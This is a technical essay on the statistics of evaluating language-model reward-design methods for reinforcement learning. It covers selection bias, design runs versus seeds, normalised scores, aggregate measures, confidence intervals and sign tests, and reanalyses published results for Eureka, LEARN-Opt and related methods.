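Each success rate in the invented table above is an average over ten repetitions of a procedure. For a search method, one repetition is a whole design run, with dozens of policy trainings. An evaluator has to decide how many times to repeat each part of this experiment, and has to score the winning rewards on data that wasn't used to select them.

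### The nested experiment

RL seeds sit inside design runs, and design runs sit inside environments. The experiment goes in this order:

1. The evaluator fixes the methods, the environments, the candidate budget and the point in training at which policies get their score.
2. In every environment, each method runs from scratch several times, with fresh output from the backbone model and different RL seeds in each search.
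3. At the end of each design run, the method picks one reward function by its own rule.
4. The evaluator trains several new policies on that reward function, with RL seeds that played no part in the search.
5. The evaluator tests each policy on new episodes and averages over the seeds, which gives one score per design run.

Each design run counts as only one score because policies trained on the same reward function share its strengths and faults. Suppose there are five design runs with five seeds each, and scores vary with a standard deviation of 15 points between design runs and 5 points between seeds. Treating the 25 trainings as independent gives a standard error of about 3 points, but the correct figure is 6.8.

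Design runs that produce nothing usable also count toward a method's results. When Wang and colleagues tried best-of-3 selection on the locomotion tasks, only five of ten runs on HalfCheetah and four of ten on Hopper yielded a result, because the other reward functions failed validation. An average over only those runs shows how the method performs when it works. A simple remedy is to give each failed run the score of the reward a user would fall back on, usually the sparse or default one, and to write this rule down in advance.

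### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose a search trains one policy with each of 80 candidate reward functions, and all 80 are equally good. The policies' scores still differ because of random seeds, say with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of 80 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks about 12 points better than it is. This selection bias grows with the number of candidates.

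| Equally good candidates | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Apparent advantage with 5 points of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 8.8 |
| 80 | 2.43 | 12.1 |
| 400 | 2.97 | 14.8 |

Patterson and colleagues describe the same problem for the settings of a learning algorithm and call it maximization bias. An author who tries more settings will report a higher best score even if the extra settings are no better.

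Real candidates differ in quality, and then part of the winner's lead is genuine. Let $\sigma_q$ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality and $\sigma_n$ that of the noise. If both are normally distributed, the winner of 80 looks better than the average candidate by

$$2.43 \sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

and the fraction $\sigma_q^2 / (\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_n^2)$ of that lead remains when someone trains new policies on the winner. With a true spread of 10 points and noise of 5, the winner looks 27 points better than average. About 22 of those points are real and 5 disappear on retraining.

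Retraining with new seeds therefore removes the inflation. Patterson and colleagues call this the two-stage approach and consider it a reasonable place to start, but they object that it discards the training runs from the selection stage and that it gives a precise score for a setting that may not be the best one available. The second objection matters less in reward design, because a method that often overlooks its best candidate should score lower for it. Repeating the whole design run shows how much this varies.

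Patterson and colleagues also suggest a procedure for settings that needs less compute. The researcher trains each setting several times, resamples the results many times, and records the highest average each time. An evaluator could use the idea for best of *N*, where the candidates are independent, but not for Eureka, where each round builds on the previous round's winner. Resampling is a good way to see how much the maximum varies, but it doesn't remove the inflation, because the highest resampled average is, in expectation, at least as high as the highest original one. The evaluator can remove it by choosing the winner with some of the training runs and scoring it with the rest.

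### Checkpoints, candidates and restarts

An author can take a maximum at several points in a reward-design experiment, and the Eureka evaluation has examples at three of them.

The smallest unit is the checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved during training. Ma and colleagues score each training run by the best of its ten checkpoints. If the ten scores fluctuated independently around the same level, the highest would on average be 1.54 standard deviations above it. The true inflation is probably smaller, since early checkpoints are usually worse and neighboring ones resemble each other.

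Ma and colleagues took the maximum over the same number of checkpoints for every method, which is sensible but doesn't correct for differences in noise. Suppose two reward functions produce policies that both average 60% success over the last part of training, but with standard deviations of 3 and 10 points. Their best-of-ten scores would be about 65% and 75%, even though the rewards are equally good. On the two-handed tasks, the training curves for Eureka's rewards were on average less smooth than those for the human rewards, which Ma and colleagues attribute to PPO settings tuned for the human rewards. Taking the maximum may therefore have helped Eureka slightly more, which is unlikely to explain its large wins but could change the result of a close comparison.

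Some of a checkpoint's higher score can be real, because a policy may get worse late in training and a user can keep the earlier copy. To allow for this, an evaluator can pick the checkpoint on one batch of test episodes and score it on another. A simpler method is to fix the scoring window in advance, as Wang and colleagues do when they average the last hundred attempts.

Eureka next takes the maximum over candidates. It trains only one policy per candidate, so a candidate can win a round because of a lucky seed. The five new trainings on the final reward keep that luck out of the reported score, but the search may still have chosen a mediocre reward over a better one. A method could reduce this risk by training three more policies on each of its top five candidates before choosing. That adds 15 trainings to the original 80, and a fair comparison would count them.

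The largest is over design runs. According to an appendix to the Eureka paper, its experiments use the best of the five restarts, except for the test of reward reflection, which uses the average because, Ma and colleagues explain, it reveals more about changes in the language model's behavior. The headline results therefore describe the best of five searches. L2R also had five runs, but the human reward was a single function. If design runs vary by 10 points, the best of five is on average almost 12 points better than a typical one.

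That is a legitimate score for the procedure "search five times and keep the best" if the best was chosen before the final trainings. If it was chosen using the final scores, they are inflated as well. In either case, the confidence intervals for the two-handed tasks can't reflect how much the outcome would change if someone ran Eureka again, because they come from 100 trainings per method, five for one final reward on each of twenty tasks.

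### Ten design runs, reported two ways

Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five IsaacLab tasks and reported both the best and the average design run, which makes their study unusually informative. Each design run had five rounds of eight candidates and used the small model gpt-4.1-nano as its backbone.

Cardenoso and Caarls used the same RL seed, 42, for every policy they trained during the searches. They then trained five policies on each final reward, one with seed 42 and four with new seeds, and tested each policy in 128 parallel copies of the environment with random starting states. They call the score of the seed-42 policy "peak performance" and the average score of the other four "generalization performance".

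Someone who needs only one good policy can keep the policy from seed 42, even if the reward wouldn't work again. But someone who needs a reward function, for example to train a modified robot next month, should look only at the scores on the new seeds, which are shown in the table.

| Task and measure | Default reward | Eureka, best run | Eureka, average run | LEARN-Opt, best run | LEARN-Opt, average run |
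|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 | 5.02 | 3.40 | 5.59 |
| Quadcopter, distance to target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Ant, forward speed | 7.04 | 7.82 | 5.55 | 8.07 | 5.30 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.79 | 5.90 | 3.99 | 5.42 | 4.46 |
| FrankaCabinet, share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

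Each of the two methods beats the default reward on four of five tasks when judged by its best run, but on none when judged by its average run. The same 100 design runs could therefore be used to report either success or failure at reward design, with accurate numbers in both cases.

Eureka's average is below the default by about two standard errors on Ant and four on Humanoid, but on Cartpole the differences from the default are within the noise. The small backbone model may partly explain the low averages. Cardenoso and Caarls repeated the LEARN-Opt experiments with several other models, including gpt-4.1-mini and gemini-2.5-flash, and nearly all the averages stayed below the default. Those models all date from 2025, and a stronger current one could well fail less often.

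The best-run scores contain some selection bias, because Cardenoso and Caarls chose the best run by its average on the same four seeds that the table reports. This bias would inflate the scores most if all ten rewards were equally good. In that case, the inflation on Ant would be 0.3 to 0.5, depending on whether we take the spread between seeds from Eureka's best reward or from the default reward. Eureka's lead of 0.78 on Ant is therefore probably real, if a little exaggerated. On Humanoid, its lead is only 0.11 and the inflation could be nearly 0.5, so there is no good evidence that even the best of ten Eureka runs beat the default. Choosing the best run on two of the new seeds and scoring it on the other two would have avoided this bias.

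Results on the search seed can be misleading. A variant of LEARN-Opt that picks its candidates with the benchmark's own performance measure, as Eureka does, beat the default on seed 42 but not on new seeds. On Ant, its average run reached 8.12 on seed 42 and 7.01 on the new seeds, against 7.04 for the default. On Quadcopter, where a smaller distance is better, its average distance was 0.35 on seed 42 and 0.46 on the new seeds, against 0.42 for the default.

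Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that LEARN-Opt's rewards may overfit the search seed. The gap on Ant is about what selection bias alone would produce, since the best of 40 equally good candidates with noise of 0.5 would look 1.1 better than it is. Seed 42 doesn't seem to be an easier seed for Ant in general, because Eureka averaged 5.28 on that seed and 5.55 on the new ones. Eureka also chose its candidates on seed 42, so it is unclear why its average didn't drop on the new seeds. Using a different seed for each search would at least prevent all ten design runs from adapting to the same one.

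### Best of ten or the average?

The choice of summary can reverse the ranking of two methods. In an invented example, method A scores 70% in every design run, while method B scores 90% in three runs out of ten and 20% in the others, averaging 41%. A is the better choice for a user who will run the method once. With three runs to choose from, B's expected best score is 66%, with four it is 73%, and with ten it is 88%. B is the better choice for anyone who can do at least four runs and tell which one succeeded.

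The best-of-ten score is the right figure for a user who will run the method ten times and can reliably pick the best run. Picking it is easy in a simulator with a good fitness function. It is harder with LEARN-Opt, which is meant for users who have no performance measure. Cardenoso and Caarls used the benchmark's measures to find LEARN-Opt's best run, but a real user would have to rely on its own evaluator, a council of three programs that are written by a language model and vote on the candidates. The best-of-ten scores would be more convincing if the council had also picked the best of the ten runs.

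Reporting the best of ten runs requires ten searches. In this study that means 400 candidates per task, so under the matched-budget rule a competing method should also get 400. The average is more useful to someone who runs a method unattended on many new tasks, or who runs it only once because each training run takes days. Listing all ten scores takes one line in an appendix and lets readers find both the best and the average.

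Ten runs also provide only one observation of the best of ten, with no indication of how much it would vary. They say more about smaller groups. An evaluator can rank the *m* design runs from worst to best by the score that a user would choose with, and let $x_{(i)}$ be the score of the run in place *i* on fresh seeds. The estimated result of running the method *k* times and keeping the winner is

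$$\hat B_k = \sum_{i=k}^{m} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{m}{k}} \, x_{(i)}$$

This estimate averages the best result from every possible group of *k* runs. With ten runs there are 120 groups of three, and the top run is in 36 of them, so it gets 30% of the weight. Plotting the estimate for *k* from one to about five shows how much readers would gain from each additional design run.

### Is it the reward or the seed?

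How an evaluator should divide trainings between design runs and seeds depends on which causes more variation. Because their main results mix the two sources, Wang and colleagues also ran a crossed design in four environments. They trained a policy on each of the 25 combinations of five one-shot reward functions and five RL seeds.

The results form a grid with a row for each reward function and a column for each seed. If the rows have very different averages and the numbers within a row are nearly equal, the reward function causes most of the variation. The estimate of the variance due to the reward function is

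$$\hat\sigma_{\text{reward}}^2 = \frac{MS_{\text{reward}} - MS_{\text{residual}}}{5}$$

Here $MS_{\text{reward}}$ is five times the variance of the row averages, and $MS_{\text{residual}}$ measures the variation left over after accounting for rows and columns. The subtraction is necessary because row averages would differ slightly by chance even if all the rewards were equally good. The estimate for seeds uses the column averages in the same way. Wang and colleagues set negative estimates to zero. The table gives each source's share of the variance, with 95% bootstrap intervals in brackets.

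| Environment | Reward function | RL seed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
| Reacher | 19% (0–70) | 23% (0–100) | 57% (0–86) |
| Hopper | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

On DoorKey-8×8, a reward function tends to either work with every seed or fail with every seed. On Hopper, the choice among the five rewards seems to matter much less than randomness in training. The residual includes cases where a seed works well with one reward but not another, and 25 training runs aren't enough to separate these from other randomness. Only the DoorKey interval is narrow enough to identify the largest source of variation with any confidence. Five rewards are also a small sample of those a language model might write.

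Wang and colleagues had first tried a simpler method. They fixed one reward function and varied the seed, then fixed one seed and varied the reward function. This attributed 276% and 440% of the total variance to seeds on the two continuous-control tasks, but a share cannot exceed 100%. The method depends on a single reward function and a single seed, either of which can be atypical. For instance, an unusually erratic reward function makes seeds look more important than they are.

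### Where to spend the repetitions

In the nested experiment, each design run gets its own seeds, so the seed and residual shares together act as variation between seeds. Let $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ now describe the scores of one method instead of the difference between two. If a search uses *C* trainings, then *R* design runs with *S* final seeds each cost $R(C + S)$ trainings. Within one environment, only the last two terms of the earlier variance formula remain, $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2/R + \sigma_{\text{seed}}^2/(RS)$. Multiplying this variance by the cost gives an expression in which *R* cancels out. The number of seeds that makes it smallest, and so buys the most precision per training, is

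$$S^* = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}}{\sigma_{\text{run}}} \sqrt{C}$$

For a search with 80 candidates, the shares in the table imply about 2 seeds per design run on DoorKey-8×8, 9 on KeyCorridor, 18 on Reacher and 32 on Hopper. These figures are rough, and 7 seeds would be enough on Hopper if the reward's share were at the top of its interval. A method that queries the language model only once needs almost no training to produce a reward, so it is best to train one policy on each of many rewards.

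The shares also come from one-shot rewards. A search discards the worst candidates, so its final rewards are probably more alike, which would call for more seeds. In Cardenoso and Caarls's experiments on Ant, however, Eureka's ten final rewards still varied by 2.17 in average speed, while the default reward varied by 0.71 between seeds. If Eureka's rewards vary about as much between seeds as the default does, roughly 90% of the variance comes from the design run, and two seeds would be enough in this case too.

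Evaluators rarely know these shares in advance, so five seeds are a decent compromise. DoorKey needs fewer and Hopper would ideally have more, but five add only 6% to the compute for an 80-candidate search.

Adding environments usually reduces the uncertainty in a general claim more than adding design runs or seeds. With the standard deviations in the earlier worked example (20 points for the interaction, 15 for design runs and 5 for seeds), five design runs in each of ten environments give a standard error of 6.7 points. One design run in each of fifty environments gives 3.5 points for about the same compute. However, few evaluators have fifty suitable environments, and they can separate the interaction from the luck of the search only if they repeat the design run in at least some environments.

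### Counting the trainings

Even a modest comparison of two search methods takes a lot of compute. The table is based on ten environments, five design runs, 80 candidates per search and five final seeds. It also includes the baselines a good comparison would have.

| Part of the experiment | Calculation | Policy trainings |
|---|---|---|
| Searches by two methods | 10 × 2 × 5 × 80 | 8,000 |
| Final trainings for both | 10 × 2 × 5 × 5 | 500 |
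| Best of 80, search and final trainings | 10 × 5 × (80 + 5) | 4,250 |
| One request to the language model | 10 × 5 × 5 | 250 |
| Sparse and hand-written rewards | 10 × 2 × 5 | 100 |
| Total | | 13,100 |

The two methods alone need 8,500 trainings, and the final trainings make up 6% of these. Reducing the final seeds from five to one would save 400 trainings but lose much of the information about each reward, while reducing the design runs from five to three would save 3,400.

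Ma and colleagues report that one Eureka run took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics cards. At that rate, the 100 design runs for the two methods could occupy one such machine for up to 100 days. This is feasible for a company or a large laboratory, but it helps explain why many researchers run each search only once or a few times.

Best of 80 can take less compute than the table shows. Because its candidates are independent, an evaluator can train 160 candidates per environment instead of 400 and draw many groups of 80 from that pool. The winners still need new training runs, and because the groups overlap, their results will vary less than those of separate searches.

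### Cheaper searches and their risks

Most of the compute goes into candidates that are later rejected, so the obvious way to reduce it is to train candidates for less time. Wang and colleagues judge each draft reward after a short probe training of 500 attempts, a sixth of the full 3,000. If the searches in the table did the same, their 8,000 trainings would use about as much compute as 1,333 full ones.

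Short probes can mislead, however. Wang and colleagues tried three probe lengths on three grid tasks, with three runs each. The final success rate averaged 62% with probes of 300 attempts, 78% with 500 and 96% with 800. Not every task improved steadily. KeyCorridor went from 49% to 40% and then to 100%, and LavaGap did slightly better with 500 than with 800. With the shortest probes, one of the three DoorKey-8×8 runs ended with no success. Wang and colleagues used the probes to give the language model feedback for its revisions, not to choose among finished candidates, so the results are only indirect evidence about selection. But selection has a similar weakness, because on a sparse task every candidate may still be at zero success when the probe ends, which makes the choice arbitrary.

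Early stopping divides training time less evenly among candidates. *ORSO* (2024) describes a method that generates a set of candidate rewards and chooses at each step which one to train further. After each step, it scores the updated policy with the task's own reward and revises its estimate of that candidate. Selection strategies of this kind typically give more training to candidates that look promising or are still uncertain, so weak ones receive little. Even a fixed schedule saves a lot of training. Training 80 candidates for 10% of the usual time, continuing the best 20 up to 40%, and finishing only the best 5 takes as much training time as 17 full runs.

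Any such early-stopping scheme tends to favor rewards that produce quick progress. With one reward, the agent may reach the key within minutes but never get through the door, while with another it learns slowly at first but solves the task. Early stopping therefore puts a design method at a disadvantage if it tends to write rewards of the second kind, even when all methods follow the same schedule. To check whether the cutoff is too early, an evaluator can train about twenty candidates to the end on the development environments and see whether their final ranking matches their ranking at the cutoff.

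Early stopping also means that candidate rewards use different numbers of simulation steps, so budgets should match in total steps rather than in number of rewards. The selected reward still needs new policies trained from scratch, because its existing policy came from the run used to select it.

Fast simulators save time without reducing the number of training steps. Ma and colleagues cite speedups of up to three orders of magnitude for IsaacGym. But an evaluator who can run only fast environments may end up with twenty tasks from a single suite. A reasonable compromise is to run the full nested experiment on fast tasks and add a few slower ones from other simulators, with one or two design runs each. Those few runs won't give precise estimates, but they could show that a method that wins easily in IsaacGym fails completely elsewhere.

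## Combining scores across environments and stating the uncertainty

After the design runs, an author has a table of scores with a row for each environment and a column for each method. The rows are in different units, so to show which method is better overall, the author has to put the scores on one scale, combine them and state how uncertain the result is. Each step can change which method ranks first.

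### How the human-normalised score fails

The human-normalised score divides a method's fitness gain over the sparse reward by the fitness gap between the hand-written and sparse rewards. This removes the units but gives more weight to environments with small gaps. If the gap is 0.1, one extra unit of fitness raises the score by 10, so an environment where the two reference rewards do about equally well can dominate the average.

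A small denominator can greatly inflate a normalised score, as it does in LavaGap, the grid world with lava. Agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without shaping, 63.6% with the hand-written reward and 88.8% with refined rewards. Dividing the 24.4-point gain from refined rewards by the 0.8-point gap between the hand-written reward and no shaping gives a normalised score of 30.5, which would add 3.4 to an average over nine tasks. The 0.8-point gap is also well within the noise. If a rerun put the hand-written reward at 60.4% and the other two success rates stayed the same, the score would drop to 6.1.

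The formula uses the absolute value of the gap, which matters here because the hand-written reward did slightly worse than the sparse one. Without the absolute value, the refined rewards would score −30.5 despite being the best result in the row. Gao et al. and Chang et al. both print the formula without it, but this doesn't change the scores in their tables because the hand-written reward beats the sparse one on every task.

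### One cabinet decides a ranking

Gao and colleagues report the average fitness of Eureka, REvolve and RF-Agent on seven IsaacGym tasks, so anyone can recompute the normalised scores. The table below is calculated from their rounded averages for GPT-4o.

| Task | Human − sparse | Eureka | REvolve | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6.61 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 1.05 |
| Anymal | 2.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
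| Humanoid | 2.88 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| Quadcopter | 1.27 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| AllegroHand | 11.38 | 1.98 | 2.03 | 2.11 |
| FrankaCabinet | 0.07 | 6.86 | 7.57 | 10.71 |
| ShadowHand | 8.52 | 1.44 | 1.05 | 1.65 |
| Average of seven | | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.68 |
| Average without FrankaCabinet | | 1.19 | 1.11 | 1.34 |

REvolve leads Eureka by 2.03 to 2.00 over all seven tasks. Without FrankaCabinet, Eureka leads by 1.19 to 1.11.

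On FrankaCabinet, the sparse reward scored 0.04 (standard deviation 0.08) and the hand-written reward scored 0.11 (standard deviation 0.07). With five training runs each, the gap of 0.07 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the true gap could easily be zero. Moving the hand-written score up or down by one standard error would put Eureka's normalised score anywhere from about 4 to 21.

On the cabinet task, REvolve and Eureka had fitness scores of 0.57 and 0.52, a difference of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.24. On ShadowHand, Eureka led by 3.25, which is more than five standard errors. Yet the cabinet task changes the difference between the two averages by 0.10 and ShadowHand changes it by only 0.05, so a difference smaller than its standard error affects the comparison more than a clear one does.

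Normalisation also limits how much a method can gain on each task. FrankaCabinet's fitness cannot exceed 1, so a perfect method would score 13.7 there, but only about 1.01 on Anymal, where the hand-written reward is nearly perfect. A large average can therefore come from tasks where the hand-written reward performs poorly.

The same task, FrankaCabinet, accounts for over half of R²E's average in the experiments by Chang and colleagues. R²E opened the cabinet every time, and the gap between the reference rewards was 0.123, so its score was 8.13. Its six scores total 14.95, an average of 2.49. Without FrankaCabinet, R²E averages 1.36 and RF-Agent 1.26, so R²E's lead shrinks from 0.34 to 0.11. The gap between the reference rewards is about three standard errors from zero here, so a rule that drops tasks with a statistically uncertain gap would have excluded FrankaCabinet from the first table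 but not from this one.

Recomputing an average is also worthwhile because the printed figure may not match the task scores. The two papers print REvolve averages of 0.67 with GPT-4o-mini and 1.85 with Qwen3-Max, but the task scores beside them average about 1.06 and 1.97.

### Better scales

Ma and colleagues knew about the outliers and limited each task's normalised score to between 0 and 3 before computing the 52% average improvement in their abstract, as they explain in an appendix. One of their printed FrankaCabinet rewards has a normalised score of 11.98. Reducing such a score to 3 lowers an average over 29 tasks by 0.31, so the upper limit makes the reported improvement more conservative. The lower limit raises the average, because a reward that does worse than the sparse one counts as equal to it. With the same limits, the GPT-4o averages in the table above become 1.45 for Eureka,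 1.38 for REvolve and 1.58 for RF-Agent. But the limit of 3 is arbitrary, and it makes all three methods tie on FrankaCabinet even though RF-Agent did best there.

It is better not to divide by the gap between two measured scores. A success rate already runs from 0 to 1 and needs no rescaling. For speeds and distances, an author can fix low and high reference values in advance, such as the fitness of a robot that does nothing and the best reported fitness.

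*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) similarly recommends normalising scores on Procgen, a suite of 16 games, using estimates of the lowest and highest possible scores. Earlier papers had divided each score by that of a standard algorithm, so the averages depended heavily on a few games. Human-normalised scores can still go in a separate column, since readers want to know whether a method beats the human designers.

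### Ways to combine the rows

Agarwal and colleagues also introduced most of the summary measures that reinforcement-learning papers now use, and a software library, rliable, that computes them. Suppose there are *M* environments with *N* runs in each, and $x_{mn}$ is the normalised score of run *n* in environment *m*. For a reward-design method, each run should be a complete run of the design process.

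The mean uses every score, so one outlier can dominate it. The median is the middle environment's score after averaging the runs in each environment. Outliers have little effect on it, but so do most other scores, and a method could score zero in almost half the environments without changing its median.

The interquartile mean (IQM), a compromise between the mean and the median, pools all *M* × *N* scores, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. In a study of 26 Atari games with 100 runs per algorithm, Agarwal and colleagues found that reliable comparisons using the median required about 50 to 100 runs, while those using the IQM required far fewer. The median was also biased when there were few runs. For one algorithm, the expected median with 5 runs differed by 0.03 from the expected median with 100 runs, which was over a third of that algorithm's improvement over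 a rival.

The IQM discards the lowest quarter of scores, so a method can fail completely in a quarter of the environments without lowering its IQM. This is a serious weakness when the claim is generality, and an author who reports the IQM should also report a measure that includes failures.

The optimality gap is one such measure. It is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target γ, usually 1:

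$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{MN} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \max(0,\; \gamma - x_{mn})$$

Scores above the target earn nothing extra, so a spectacular result on one task cannot hide a failure on another.

A performance profile shows the whole distribution. For each threshold τ, it gives the share of all runs that score higher:

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of runs with } x_{mn} > \tau}{MN}$$

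If one method's curve is higher throughout, that method is better at every threshold, but the curves often cross. In the task averages from the GPT-4o table, for example, Eureka exceeds 1.2 on more tasks than REvolve (three versus two), but REvolve exceeds 2 on more tasks than Eureka (two versus one).

The probability of improvement compares two methods directly:

$$P(X > Y) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} P(X_m > Y_m)$$

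To estimate each term, an author compares every run of X with every run of Y in that environment and counts a tie as half a win. This ignores the size of the improvement, so the environments' scores don't need a common scale. A rough estimate from the published means and standard deviations, assuming normal distributions, gives Eureka a 59% chance of beating REvolve and RF-Agent a 77% chance of beating Eureka. These probabilities apply to retraining on finished rewards, because the published standard deviations measure variation between those training runs.

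Average rank also needs no common scale. An evaluator ranks the methods in each environment, gives tied methods the average of their places, and averages each method's ranks over the environments. But a method's rank depends on which other methods are in the table. Eureka and REvolve each beat the other on three tasks and tied on Anymal, so their average ranks would be equal in a table of only these two. Adding RF-Agent puts Eureka slightly ahead, with an average rank of 2.36 to REvolve's 2.43, only because Eureka tied with RF-Agent on Quadcopter.

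The next table applies these measures to the seven tasks. The IQM, which normally pools individual runs, here uses the task averages.

| Measure | Eureka | REvolve | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.68 |
| Median | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| Interquartile mean | 1.20 | 1.09 | 1.33 |
| Tasks above 1 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
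| Average rank (lower is better) | 2.36 | 2.43 | 1.21 |

RF-Agent comes first on every measure, so the paper's main conclusion holds whichever one is used, but the size of its lead varies. REvolve is ahead of Eureka only on the mean. Authors should choose the main measure before seeing the results, report at least one other, and include the full table of unscaled scores so that readers can compute the rest.

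### What an interval covers

An interval shows how much a result might change if someone repeated part of the experiment. Two intervals around the same number can differ widely because they account for repeating different parts.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend using the stratified bootstrap to calculate confidence intervals. For each environment, this method draws *N* runs at random from the *N* observed runs, with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It then computes the summary measure from the combined sample and repeats both steps thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. In their tests, these intervals worked well with ten runs per environment but were too narrow with three.

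Every resample contains the same environments, so this interval applies only to them. If the runs all train policies on one finished reward, the interval also leaves out variation between reward searches.

To account for the choice of environments, the program has to draw environments as well. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that tune the settings of machine-learning systems, does this by resampling its tasks 20,000 times. Each resample keeps the original number of tasks from every research category and uses the same tasks for all methods. Some agents ran only once per task, so their intervals reflect the choice of tasks but not variation between runs.

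The uncertainty can depend heavily on whether the tasks are treated as fixed or as a sample from a larger population. RF-Agent's lead over Eureka in the GPT-4o table is 0.68. If the seven tasks and their reference scores are treated as fixed, so that only variation between retrainings counts, the 95% interval for the lead is about 0.1 to 1.3. If the tasks are treated as a sample, a standard *t* calculation gives an interval of about −0.6 to 2.0. Most of that width comes from FrankaCabinet. Without it, the lead is only 0.14, with a much narrower interval of 0.01 to 0.28. Choosing a better scale in advance would have avoided this problem, but dropping a task after seeing its result does not solve it.

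Resampling environments gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few environments. With five, the bootstrap interval is typically about 37% narrower than the correct *t* interval, even if the differences are normally distributed. With twenty, it is about 9% narrower. An author with five environments should use the *t* interval or make a claim only about the average over those five.

Scores from related environments may not be independent. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long data analyses, scores many turns from the same task. Because those turns are not independent, its program draws whole tasks with all their turns. An evaluator can do the same with families of reward-design tasks, for instance by keeping the four Bi-DexHands door tasks together.

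A benchmark with several levels may need resampling at more than one of them. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) evaluate agents that operate mobile apps, each with many test scenarios. They resample the scenarios and the levels below them but keep the apps fixed, because they chose the apps deliberately. Their interval therefore covers new scenarios in the same apps but not new apps. Evaluations of reward design can similarly resample suites, environments or only design runs, and the choice should match how general the claim is.

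The interval around an average or percentage can also have zero width. R²E scored 1.0000 ± 0.0000 on FrankaCabinet, and resampling five identical scores always gives the same score. For counts of successes, D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which stays sensible near 0% and 100%. If all five training runs succeed, the Wilson interval is 57% to 100%, which better reflects the uncertainty left after five runs.

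### Differences and failed runs

Readers often check whether two methods' intervals overlap, but *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) warns against treating overlap as evidence of no difference. Suppose two methods succeed 70% and 84% of the time, each with a standard error of 4 points. Their intervals, 62 to 78 and 76 to 92, overlap, but the interval for the 14-point difference runs from 3 to 25 and excludes zero. Authors should report an interval for the difference, computed from the differences within each environment. Pairing the scores this way also removes variation that arises because some environments are harder for both methods.

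An interval for an average narrows as the number of runs grows, even if individual runs remain just as unpredictable. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 control tasks. Only about 32% of the score distributions were compatible with a normal distribution. On one pendulum task, about 30% of the PPO runs failed, and all of those failures fell more than one standard deviation from the mean.

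One proposal is to report the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. With only five or ten design runs, those percentiles are close to the worst and best scores, so an author may as well list every run. A user who plans to run a method once needs to know that three runs in ten fail, and neither a mean nor its interval shows this.

### Counting wins

A simple test over environments needs no scale and no assumption about the shape of the scores. The sign test counts the environments where method A beats method B and asks how often a fair coin would give a result at least as lopsided. For *k* wins in *n* environments, where *k* is more than half of *n*, the two-sided probability is

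$$p = 2 \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

In a two-sided sign test, five wins in five environments give *p* = 2/32, or 0.0625, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05 even if every win is large and backed by a hundred seeds. Six out of six give 0.031, and seven out of seven give 0.016. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also considers the relative sizes of the differences, but its two-sided *p*-value cannot fall below 0.0625 with five environments either.

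One method rarely wins in every environment, so a realistic test needs more environments than this. Suppose A is truly better in 80% of environments. With ten environments, A needs at least nine wins to reach *p* < 0.05 and has a 38% chance of getting them. With twenty, it needs at least fifteen, and the chance rises to 80%.

Agarwal and colleagues advise reporting intervals instead of significance tests, partly because readers take a non-significant result as proof that there is no effect. This is good advice for the main result, but the sign test is still a useful check when a paper's argument is based on the number of tasks its method won.

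### Reading Eureka's 83%

In the best-known count of this kind, Ma and colleagues claim that Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, which matches 24 wins and 5 losses. The sign test gives *p* = 0.0005. If the tasks were independent draws from some population, the Wilson interval for the share of wins would be 65% to 92%.

However, the body of the paper reports that Eureka "exceeds or performs on par" with the human rewards on all nine IsaacGym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. The 24 tasks counted as wins in the abstract therefore include an unstated number of ties. A sign test normally leaves ties out. If nine of the 24 were ties, 15 wins and 5 losses would remain, and *p* would be 0.04. With ten ties, *p* would be 0.06.

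An appendix breaks the two-handed results down by task, but it shows the success rates in a bar chart, so readers have to judge bar heights to tell a tie from a narrow win. On IsaacGym, ties are likely on tasks where scores are near the ceiling, such as Anymal.

The two benchmarks also give different amounts of support. If there were no ties, nine out of nine on IsaacGym gives *p* = 0.004, and fifteen out of twenty on the two-handed tasks gives *p* = 0.04. A single tie among the fifteen would raise the second value to 0.06.

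The twenty two-handed tasks are not independent, because they all use the same pair of hands. One way to allow for this is to count each robot once. The paper counts ten robots, one for each of the nine IsaacGym tasks plus the pair of hands. Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine IsaacGym tasks and on most of the two-handed tasks. Counting all ten robots as wins gives *p* = 0.002, so sharing a robot does not by itself undermine the result. Ties matter more. If five of the ten were ties, the remaining five wins would give *p* = 0.0625. If results depend mainly on the suite, there are only two cases, and two wins out of two give *p* = 0.5.

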